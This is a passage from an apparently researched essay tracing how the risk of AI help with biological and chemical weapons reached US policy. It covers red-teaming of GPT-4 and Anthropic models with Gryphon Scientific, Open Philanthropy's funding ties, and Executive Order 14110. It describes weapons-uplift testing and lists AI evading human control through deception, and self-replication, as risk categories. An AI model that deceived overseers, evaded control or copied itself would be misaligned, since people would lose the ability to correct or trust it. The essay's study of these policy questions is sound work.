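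The proposal would also have closed the largest gap in the dual-use rules, which mostly bind people who take federal money. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted the tests to apply regardless of who funded a model, and named Google DeepMind as a private developer of leading biological models. They thought the United States was a promising place to start because 58 per cent of the publications they counted on such models had an American author, as did 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing power.

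### Understand first, or regulate first?

Around the time the article appeared, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had earlier questioned the toxin-generation experiment, criticized the proposal at an event in Washington. She said making biological weapons was "very complex, very complicated" and that people should understand what the models could do before regulating them. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* also reported that experts from OpenAI and RAND, among others, thought current language models did not increase the risk.

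Anita Cicero, the centre's deputy director and a co-author of the *Science* article, replied that policymakers should listen to what AI developers expected of their next models. She added that automated laboratories, some of which customers can use remotely, might carry out much of the trial and error that now requires an expert.

The reply relied on AI companies' forecasts, which makes it harder to show that the concern was independent of them. A better defence of the article is that it proposed testing models first and restricting only those that failed. Testing a model is one way to understand it, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

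However, a mandatory test is useful only if it measures the right thing. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published that December, Peppin and colleagues warned governments against requiring assessments without sound theory or methods. The centre conceded much of this in December 2025, when Jassi Pannu told Congress that experts still had no comprehensive shared understanding of which capabilities of biological models were dangerous, how to test for them or what to do about them. This was the knowledge Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had asked for, and it was still missing sixteen months after the *Science* article. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the consequences of waiting for it, since a developer cannot take back a model once it is online.

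### From the *Science* article to Congress

In December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) made the same case to the US AI Safety Institute, saying that the institute's definition of chemical and biological models was very broad and that many of those models would need no safety measures. A month earlier, researchers from the centre and RAND had published a related article in *Nature*, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). It began by describing tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well OpenAI's GPT-4o helped people with routine laboratory work. One of the RAND authors, Greg McKelvey, had attended the November 2023 meeting.

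Pannu gave the fullest statement of the centre's position to a House subcommittee on 17 December 2025. The chairman, John Joyce, a physician, praised AI's promise for patients but asked whether existing safeguards were adequate (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*). Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, described biological models as relatively neglected compared with language models. The big AI companies tested their chatbots for biological risks and trained them to refuse some requests, but developers of biological models often released them without basic safety assessments.

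She made five recommendations. Congress should let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, decide which few biological models needed oversight. Congress should also give CAISI enough money to keep track of language models, AI agents and laboratory robots. The White House science office should write rules for access to sensitive biological data, and NIH should cover AI-designed organisms in its new biosafety policy. Finally, Congress should regulate companies that make DNA.

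The point about NIH came from an experiment reported in September 2025, in which researchers used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and made working viruses from them. NIH wrote its guidelines on the assumption that a scientist chooses each genetic change and can tell a safety committee about it in advance. If a model generates the changes, it is unclear when the committee should review the design or how it should judge the danger.

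Pannu's group had proposed five levels of security for biological data, from open access to the strictest controls. Most data would remain open, and approved researchers could work with the most sensitive data in secure computing environments. Pannu compared this to the limits on access to medical and genetic records, which scientists already accept to protect privacy.

Pannu also told the subcommittee that the administration's new DNA-screening policy was well past its 90-day deadline. The White House policy on dangerous research, issued in July 2026, then did not restrict most purely computational work. As Nextgov noted, the same administration's AI Action Plan had warned in 2025 that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens.

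### Where the two organisations stand on the five tests

Neither organisation has a strong claim to have warned about AI and weapons before the AI companies did. The centre's only early text on the subject is a short passage from 2020. NTI had worked on DNA screening and laboratory safety for years, but its AI report came out almost a year after ChatGPT and three months after Amodei's Senate testimony. Both organisations' concern about pandemics and the misuse of biology is much older.

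NTI's report was part of an existing programme on new biological technologies, and nobody outside NTI appears to have requested it. The centre called the November meeting itself, but afterwards it mostly responded to the government. Of the 13 policy documents on its AI page, nine respond to a request for comments, a draft or a report from a federal body. Several of those requests came out of the AI order, which therefore determined much of what the centre worked on.

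Philanthropy paid for most of the work. Open Philanthropy funded the centre's 2018 technology report and supported four of the *Science* article's authors. NTI thanks Fidelity Charitable, which distributes money for individual donors, so the original source of the money is not public. Microsoft, which contributed to the UN programme behind the 2020 paper, is the only technology company named as a funder in the documents.

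Both organisations could rely on their own people for biology, medicine and law, but they needed help with AI. Google DeepMind staff commented on NTI's draft, and Pannu had once worked at Google on AI for diagnosis. After its meeting, the centre wrote that developers were best placed to understand what their models could do, and biosecurity experts to judge the threat. That is probably true, so outsiders could say which disasters mattered most but needed the companies to tell them how close a model was to causing one.

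In 2020, the centre founded a bipartisan steering committee on pandemic preparedness with members of Congress and former officials. The committee had held more than 20 sessions by the time Inglesby testified. Congressional offices therefore knew the centre before AI became an issue, and would have had reason to invite its director whether or not any company recommended him.

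## What AI companies and shared funders contributed, 2018–2023

By the end of 2023, biosecurity groups and AI companies were testing models together, attending the same meetings and in some cases taking money from the same foundation. An early date on a document therefore only partly answers the companies' critics, who can point to what the companies stood to gain and to their close ties with the people who agreed with them.

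### Why weapons would suit a company

Weapons are a convenient danger for an AI company to talk about, because most of the harm lies in the future. Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that AI systems might make large-scale misuse of biology possible in two to three years. He listed bias, privacy and copyright among the risks of systems already in use or about to be. Rules on those risks could cost a company money immediately, while rules on future weapons would at first mostly require it to run tests.

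Companies also control much of the evidence. Outsiders can check a chatbot for biased answers themselves, but a thorough weapons test needs scarce experts and a model without its usual safeguards, and the testers then keep the details secret. *Propaganda or Science*, a blog post from late 2023, reviews the evidence that freely downloadable language models could help bioterrorists. It objects that the best of this evidence came from Anthropic and relied on data nobody outside the company could see.

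The danger is also an argument for closed models. A developer can watch how customers use a model on its own computers and can change or withdraw it, but it can't do this with copies people have downloaded. Amodei warned the senators that bad actors might repurpose open-source models if those models became powerful enough. The next day, Anthropic gave a similar warning about biology in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Strict rules based on this argument would hurt Anthropic less than a rival such as Meta, which lets people download its models.

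In Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, said that a focus on existential dangers would lead to policies that were "fundamentally inappropriate" for the harms AI was already doing. She feared that a licensing system would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might deal with AI once and then lose interest. If so, whoever chose which dangers it addressed would have a great deal of influence.

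Raji and Venkatasubramanian were talking mainly about AI as a threat to human survival, which Politico treated as closely related to biosecurity. Amodei put threats to humanity as a whole in a separate category, later and more abstract, so someone who dismisses talk of extinction might still accept what he said about biology. Not all the companies wanted the licensing rule that Raji feared. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to license developers, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners."

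These arguments give the companies a motive, but do not show that the companies started the concern or promoted it for that reason.

### What OpenAI staff left out in 2018

Amodei and Clark had both written about the misuse of AI before helping to found Anthropic. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm over the following five years. Three of the 26 authors, including Amodei and Clark, worked at OpenAI, and another, Helen Toner, worked at Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work. The project grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which people from DeepMind, Google and Microsoft also attended.

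"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Brundage et al., 2018) hardly mentions biological weapons, though it would have been a natural place for a company that already wanted to draw attention to them to do so. It covers attacks on computers, physical attacks with drones and other robots, and political abuses such as mass surveillance, propaganda and faked video. It cites chemical and biological weapons as examples of other dual-use problems whose rules AI researchers might study, and it recommends the argument over gain-of-function research as a model for debating the publication of risky work. It doesn't suggest that AI might add to the dangers biosecurity deals with.

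Two months later, the OPCW's scientific advisers wrote that AI might give people access to procedures for making toxic chemicals. In June 2018 the National Academies committee explained how software might replace some of a biologist's expertise. Government advisers therefore described the link between AI and chemical and biological weapons in the same year that a group including OpenAI staff, looking specifically for malicious uses of AI, left it out. This is good evidence that the idea did not start at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues also wrote at length about surveillance and disinformation, the kind of everyday harms that critics want governments to deal with, which counts against the claim that concern about weapons was a distraction planned years in advance.

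*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) anticipated part of the critics' complaint. It warned that worries about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for more secrecy than necessary, for instance when a company's real motive was to stay competitive. But it also suggested that researchers study "central access", in which customers use a model through a provider without seeing its technical details. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in much this way in 2020, and the drug-discovery firm behind the toxin-generation experiment later cited OpenAI's controls as an example to follow. Because this arrangement can both prevent misuse and protect a business, outsiders can infer little about why a company adopts it.

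They also recommended red teaming, a practice from the military and computer security in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming became the companies' main way of testing for weapons risks.

### GPT-4's outside testers

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023. Recruitment began five months after the paper on the toxin-generation experiment and three months before ChatGPT came out. Nothing public shows that the paper prompted OpenAI's tests, or that OpenAI was the organisation that asked Sean Ekins's firm for help with a language model that year.

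More than 50 people took part in OpenAI's red team, over six months according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, law, education, healthcare and fairness. Weapons were one of 12 subjects on OpenAI's published list of risks, which also included invented facts, social bias, privacy and economic effects. The list's breadth suggests that OpenAI was not using weapons to hide more ordinary harms.

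The weapons testers explored whether the model could supply information needed to develop, acquire or disperse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reprints the safety document, says in a footnote that OpenAI took its definition of proliferation from NATO. The company appears to have adopted the CBRN category from the security field.

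The testers thought the main risk was that GPT-4 could save people time by finding public but obscure information and explaining it to non-experts. They did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for a weapon. Gaulkin (2023) interviewed one of them, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Kahn had spent about ten hours testing the model, mostly a version without the usual safety measures. She had looked for anything that made it much more dangerous than Google, and said, "I didn't think it was that scary."

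Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told the Financial Times that he had used GPT-4, connected to outside sources of information, to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. Like the toxin-generation experiment, this showed what a professional chemist could get from software, but not what a beginner could do with it.

John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who studies how to evaluate AI, told Gaulkin that a state using AI to design harmful compounds directly would probably be worse than anyone using GPT-4. He had read policy papers about weapons as a future threat, but could not recall a developer reporting what happened when someone tried to use an existing system to make them. OpenAI contributed by publishing such results about its own product. Burden also warned that companies testing their own models may feel pressure to hide what they find.

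OpenAI said it had chosen its subjects partly by considering risks already seen in AI systems and fields in which users were showing more interest. It acknowledged that its way of finding experts had probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms." That supports the critics, since it means a company's own idea of danger influenced what the experts examined. It also suggests that academics influenced the choice.

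Some of the testers had ties to AI policy. Heather Frase, who tested GPT-4 for its usefulness to criminals, worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *OpenAI's red team*. Jason Matheny founded CSET, a Georgetown think tank that Politico describes as almost entirely funded by Open Philanthropy.

### Anthropic and Gryphon Scientific

Anthropic's best-documented early tests began in February 2023. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a Senate forum that December that Anthropic had approached his biosecurity consultancy and asked it to test Anthropic's models. Anthropic therefore chose the question, and the knowledge needed to answer it came from Gryphon, whose staff already included people with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity.

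Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge that might hold an attacker back. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the testers asked each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. With the developers' help, Gryphon then tested versions that stood in for models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse.

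Casagrande based his warning on that trend. He wrote that Gryphon would probably have concluded the risk was low if it had done the work a year earlier, and that he expected the next generation of models to make fewer errors. He also wrote that this kind of testing can show whether a model knows something, but not whether the knowledge would be enough to help an attacker, or whether a search engine or a library would have served just as well. The MIT classroom exercise that June had the same limits.

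Casagrande's December statement to senators included early results from a comparison of attack plans that RAND had run with Gryphon. Teams with a language model did significantly better on the operational side of the plans than teams with only the internet, but not on the science. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. In January, RAND published what appears to be the same trial and reported a somewhat less worrying result, with no significant difference between the two groups.

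Gryphon had a commercial interest in the subject, because AI developers were hiring it to study the risks of their products. Casagrande wrote that he was glad of their attention and that the models' abilities had "surprised and dismayed" him. But he also told the senators that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to establish how much a model would help. A contractor who only wanted to alarm them would not have emphasised this.

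Anthropic hired Gryphon again to work out which misuses its models should refuse to help with. More than 20 biosecurity experts attended workshops on this. They widened the company's idea of the danger by listing misuses beyond weapons, including damage to ecosystems and attempts to reconstruct information removed from sensitive scientific papers.

### What Amodei told the Senate

In his testimony of 25 July 2023, Amodei described the work done with the biosecurity experts, without naming Gryphon. He said that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps in causing harm with biology, though "incompletely and unreliably". If the trend continued for two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces unless developers added safeguards. He gave few details in public and offered senators a private briefing.

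He also said that some of the knowledge could not be found on Google or in textbooks. This implied a comparison with ordinary research that Anthropic had not yet measured. His forecast to the senators rested on unpublished tests without a control group. In an article the next day, Anthropic described its six months of work with biosecurity experts, including more than 150 hours of testing, and said that comparing the models with a search engine was a very important experiment to run. It believed that models could already give an attacker some advantage over the internet alone, but that the effect was probably small.

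Some of Amodei's advice closely fits the critics' account, because he ranked a future danger above present ones and asked the government to do the same. He wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, and he said that national-security risks, such as the misuse of biology, should have "top priority". The tests "could also cover" bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright.

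Other parts fit less well with the idea that Anthropic only wanted to change the subject. He wanted Congress to make the tests compulsory, and admitted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. Anthropic could have changed the subject without proposing a rule that might keep its own product off the market. The proposal would still have helped Anthropic if it could afford the tests more easily than its rivals.

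Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, by then the head of RAND, had already mentioned similar concerns to the Senate in testimony on 8 March 2023. Matheny had worked on biosecurity before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so he had his own knowledge of the field. Amodei's warning still seems to have made an impression. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that senators of both parties had expressed alarm at the hearing.

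Anthropic gave two further reasons for concentrating on national security. One was that governments were "naturally familiar with" the area, which made it easier for officials and companies to work together. The other was that the work would be practice for dealing with longer-term risks. Amodei told the Senate that those risks were too abstract to make policy about directly, and that it might be best to approach them through more imminent ones. Anthropic similarly expected its methods for testing AI systems' biological knowledge to help it test later for problems such as deception.

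These reasons suggest that the influence was more ordinary than either side usually describes. Security officials already had a category, experts and budgets for such weapons. Anthropic wanted them to take AI seriously, and it approached them by raising a danger they already feared. That would explain why weapons became so prominent in company statements around 2023 without anyone having invented the danger. But it also means that a company helped decide which of several dangers officials heard about first.

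The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026, and later tests have partly supported it. The trend continued, as he predicted, but these studies did not show a model supplying every missing piece. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its newest model had given novices some help in a small controlled study, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said AI systems could soon help people develop biological weapons, but called the evidence "limited and contested". Even in Anthropic's 2026 trial with biologists, the evaluators judged none of the plans fully workable.

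### From tests to company rules

In July 2023 Anthropic described its biology work as a test project and said it had advocated for the voluntary AI safety commitments that companies made at the White House that month. Anthropic called this kind of testing a core area of its research in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, its answers to questions from the British government.

The companies also began to address weapons in their own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, cited help with biological weapons as an example. In December, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which made chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats one of four risk categories the company would track. OpenAI's March account of its GPT-4 tests had already mentioned all four kinds of weapon,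 but the new policies tied such tests to decisions about what the companies could release.

Outside groups soon used the same vocabulary. In February 2024, SecureBio recommended three kinds of "evaluations for CBRN risks from AI" to the US standards agency. By then, readers could no longer tell from a document's wording whether its writers had got the idea from security officials, AI companies or one another.

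### One foundation, many recipients

A third explanation is that the companies and the outside groups agreed because the same people funded both. The main candidate for a shared funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members often prioritize preventing global catastrophes. Politico reported the following grants.

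| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| Before its 2019 launch | CSET | $55 million |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million |
| 2022 | First group of Horizon technology fellows | Nearly $3 million |
| Late 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million |
| April 2023 | RAND, for research on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million |
| May 2023 | RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million |

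The foundation has also supported many of the biosecurity groups that later worked on AI. It has been a major funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security since at least 2017, and has funded SecureBio and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work on biology. At Oxford, it supported Sandbrink and the Future of Humanity Institute. These recipients account for most of the philanthropically funded work on AI and biological weapons up to 2023.

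Open Philanthropy's links with AI companies were personal as well as financial. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. In September 2023 Matheny joined Anthropic's five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust while running RAND and deciding how to spend its Open Philanthropy grants.

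### Fellows in Washington

The foundation's money also paid for staff in government offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Politico says Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, paid the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing at which Amodei testified, also had such a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI.

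Young's fellow worked on biosecurity and, according to Young's office, had little to do with AI. Young was also a member of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The Johns Hopkins centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative sent that commission their joint proposals on AI the following year, so Open Philanthropy had paid for some of the people advising the commission and for a fellow who worked for one of its members. That does not mean the fellow did anything improper, but a senator who heard similar concerns from his staff and from outside experts might have taken them for independent opinions.

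Open Philanthropy had advertised for applicants on its own website, so Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the foundation's influence covert. Its *Technology Policy Fellowship* offered training and placements for people interested in "high-priority emerging technologies, especially AI and biotechnology". According to a related document, last updated in August 2022, the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but did not expect them to hold any particular view. The foundation had therefore put AI and biotechnology into one programme before ChatGPT came out. David Skaggs, a former congressman and chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, still thought that paying fellows through Horizon made the source of the money hard to see.

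RAND is the clearest example of how such work could influence policy. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a proposal to license advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. In September he warned a Senate panel about catastrophic risks from AI, especially biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that this and other testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that in October Matheny told a meeting at RAND that its analyses had informed new export controls and a White House action due the following week. He was describing his own organisation's success, so officials' records would be better evidence.

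RAND was not alone. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had opened in Washington within months, most of them linked to effective altruism.

### Does the money explain the agreement?

Open Philanthropy and its grantees rejected this account. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, told Politico that it supported many people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and that the OpenAI grant was for safety work, not an investment. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND said funders could not influence its findings. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones, though Venkatasubramanian and others thought such rules would help the leading companies.

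The post *Propaganda or Science* says that Open Philanthropy funded almost all the bad papers it examines, and accuses the foundation of paying for research that would always reach the same conclusion. Denials from people with a stake in the matter are weak evidence against this, but there are also counterexamples. Smith, replying to the post, pointed to work the foundation had funded and the post had left out, which argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that restricting access would not reduce that risk much. RAND, which had taken more than $15 million from the foundation in 2023, reported in January 2024 that chatbots had made no significant difference in its own trial. Another reader, commenting on the post, agreed that the research was weak and biased but thought the post exaggerated in places.

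The dates of the grants also make it less likely that the funder simply directed this work. Open Philanthropy was funding the Johns Hopkins centre at least six years before the centre began regular work on AI. The centre's 2018 technology report, which Open Philanthropy funded, did not include AI among its 15 examples. If the foundation had been paying biosecurity experts to warn about AI, it would presumably have wanted results sooner.

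But a funder can influence a debate without telling anyone what to conclude. If it finds people who already worry about catastrophes and pays them to work on the subject full-time, officials will hear from more of them, and all of them may be sincere. This seems the most likely effect of Open Philanthropy's money. It would better explain why so many institutions took up AI and biology in 2023 than why anyone first thought of the connection.

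Open Philanthropy's grants also cannot explain the concern that arose in government-supported work. The OPCW's scientific advisers, the Spiez workshops, the National Academies study and the software used in the toxin-generation experiment all received public money. People involved in this work had connected AI with chemical or biological weapons by March 2022 without those grants.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

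The best evidence of company influence would be records of what officials believed before and after meeting the companies. Amodei said Anthropic had briefed several people in government and private research institutes by July 2023, and that all of them found the results disquieting. Notes from those meetings might show whether the officials were hearing about the risk for the first time or had asked for the briefing because they were already worried. Early drafts of laws and orders would also be evidence if they contained wording that a company had supplied. To show that concern about weapons served as a distraction, a critic would also need evidence that the same companies were resisting rules on bias, privacy or copyright while asking for rules on weapons.

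Grant applications and agreements are useful evidence of a funder's influence because they would show whether the funder or the recipient proposed the subject. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND left the spending to Matheny's discretion, which suggests that the foundation was backing a person whose views it knew rather than ordering particular studies. Comparing biosecurity groups that took the foundation's money with similar groups that did not would also help test its influence. If both sets of groups turned to AI in early 2023, ChatGPT is a more likely cause than the grants.

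Agreement counts as independent only if people with no ties to the AI companies or the shared funders reached the same concern from their own knowledge. The government-funded work of 2018 to 2022 meets this standard for AI that designs harmful agents. The case is weaker for chatbots that coach beginners. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, before Sandbrink's paper and the MIT classroom exercise, which both date from June 2023. The closest thing to an earlier outside warning is the OPCW's 2018 sentence about access to procedures, but it does not mention chatbots or beginners. Unless a clear outside description of the danger from before August 2022 turns up, the companies have a good claim to have been the first to test for it, with help from experts who had learned about weapons elsewhere.

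Even complete records might not distinguish between the explanations for someone like Matheny, who had long-standing ties to biosecurity, the government and Open Philanthropy. He warned the Senate about AI in March 2023, a month before the first of that year's grants to RAND and six months before he joined Anthropic's trust. Neither started his concern about biological weapons, but the grants gave him $15.5 million to spend on AI and biosecurity.

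## How weapons risk entered government AI policy, 2023–2026

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made promises to the White House about AI. This was four months after Matheny's warning to the Senate and four days before Amodei's. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). These promises are probably the first American AI policy to name chemical and biological weapons.

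The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) sets out what they agreed. Before a major release, a company would have its own staff and outsiders attack the new model to find its flaws. It would pay particular attention to five subjects:

- "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as lower barriers to developing or using weapons
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
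- what a model can do when someone connects it to other tools, including physical systems
- a model's ability to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The testing promise covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so no existing product had to change.

The document cites no source for its list. The most likely source is the companies' own practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already brought in specialists to test for biological risks, and Anthropic said it had advocated for the commitments. But Anthropic's statement was about the commitments as a whole and does not show who wrote the line on weapons. That line cannot simply have been copied from OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, because that document also covered nuclear weapons and the list does not.

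### The executive order, clause by clause

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) deals with weapons mainly in section 4, in several separate clauses that do not all seem to have the same origin.

The order's strictest duties apply to any "dual-use foundation model", which it defines as a model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's three examples are lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counts even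 if its developer has added safeguards.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that July, contained a very similar list. Its first item was a model that let a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons. It also included cyberattack and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's version is "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Wording this similar is unlikely to have been written independently. Both texts also take the first part of their definition from the Stanford researchers who coined the term "foundation model" in 2021.

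The only evidence is the similarity between the two texts. The order has no footnotes, and both texts might derive from an unpublished briefing or draft. Still, they are similar enough to make the article, or something else by its authors, the best candidate for the source of the order's wording. Seven of the article's 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft among their employers or affiliations. The others came mostly from universities and think tanks. Two of the 24, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, had led the 2018 survey of malicious uses of AI that left out biological weapons.

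Anderljung and colleagues cited the toxin-generation experiment in a footnote to support their example about weapons. The experiment may therefore have influenced the order through their article, which company staff helped to write, much as the invented toxicologist's paper reached lawmakers through a company. The experiment had also reached the government directly, when the researchers who ran it briefed the White House science office in March 2022.

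The drafters of the order dropped the article's example of personalised disinformation and widened "biological or chemical" to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately excluded narrow tools from their proposal, including models built to find toxic compounds, and suggested covering them with more targeted rules. But the order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so that clause must have come from another source, which no public record identifies.

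The order required companies developing a dual-use foundation model to report to the government, including on the results of their safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to report any tests on four subjects: help for non-state groups with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These are the first four subjects of the July commitments, in the same sequence. The White House had published those commitments itself, so the drafters needed no other source for the list. The fifth subject, bias and discrimination, is missing. A critic could reasonably say that an everyday harm was dropped when the commitments became requirements, although the order deals with discrimination at length elsewhere.

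Three departments received tasks:

- **Homeland Security** had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, and to recommend how the government should oversee such models.
- **Defense** had 120 days to hire the National Academies to study how AI could increase or reduce biological risks, including the risks of training AI on the government's own data about pathogens.
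- **Energy** had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether a model's answers could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to infrastructure.

A participant's account of why the work went to Homeland Security appears below. The Defense task resembles the Pentagon's 2016 request that the same institution study synthetic biology, but only in procedure. Energy's list starts with nuclear threats and ends with energy security, which suggests that somebody based it on the department's existing responsibilities.

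The clauses on DNA synthesis have the clearest origin, because the order told the White House science office to build its screening framework on existing government guidance. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown think tank CSET, adds that biosecurity experts, including the government's own advisory board, had recommended mandatory screening for years. It also remarks that readers might be surprised to find DNA synthesis in an order about AI. The order gave a new reason for screening, stating that AI could substantially increase the misuse of synthetic DNA. CSET pointed out that the rule would not stop a lone attacker who had no federal research money.

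### RAND's part in the drafting

The best-known claim about who wrote section 4 is that RAND supplied drafts for it. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding documents. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to the Senate in September 2023, the month before Biden signed it.

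The letter is partisan. It presents the order as a scheme to censor Americans and calls its testing standards "woke", although the clauses on weapons have nothing to do with political speech. For its claim about the six recommendations, it cites only the testimony and the order as a whole. But RAND and its critics agree that RAND helped, though they disagree about how much. RAND's own acknowledgement is better evidence of its involvement than any resemblance between texts, but it does not show which sentences RAND supplied.

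RAND is not an AI company, though Matheny had ties to both Anthropic and Open Philanthropy by then. The White House also had its own reasons to listen to him. He had worked there on technology and national security from 2021 to 2022, and was in the science office when the scientists who ran the toxin-generation experiment briefed that office. No public record shows whether he attended the briefing.

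The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* is a generally suspicious account, but its reporter concedes that ties between officials and a think tank do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated the officials' opinions. AlterNet later quoted one of those officials, Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan, as saying that the administration had been "very alert" to AI's biological risks. He pointed to the order's long section on biology. Buchanan was advising Anthropic by then, which is a reason to treat his recollection with caution but not to dismiss it.

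Officials also heard from people who had tested chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, the former UN weapons inspector whose consultancy Anthropic had hired, brought a box of test tubes to a White House briefing. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had told him what he needed. Casagrande was already a weapons expert, but his recent experience with language models came partly from work for an AI company, so his briefing can't be attributed entirely to concern from inside or outside the companies.

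### Why nuclear and radiological weapons came too

Most early work on AI and weapons was about chemistry or biology. Nobody had published a nuclear equivalent of the toxin-generation experiment or the MIT classroom exercise. Yet the order's definition includes nuclear and radiological weapons, as do many later laws. The 2023 texts varied considerably in which weapons they named.

| Text | Date | Weapons named |
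|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 | March | All four kinds |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July | Biological, chemical |
| Voluntary commitments | July | Biological, chemical, radiological |
| Order: definition of a model | October | All four kinds |
| Order: interim reporting rule | October | Biological |
| Order: Energy's testing tools | October | Nuclear, biological, chemical |
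| Order: Homeland Security's evaluation | October | All four, with a focus on biological |

One explanation is that governments already had CBRN offices, which may have supplied the full list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If so, the full list should appear when officials write for their own agencies, the work should go to existing offices, and the nuclear part should have less AI research behind it than the rest. All three predictions hold fairly well. For example, nuclear weapons are missing from the text the companies signed in July but appear in the one the government issued in October.

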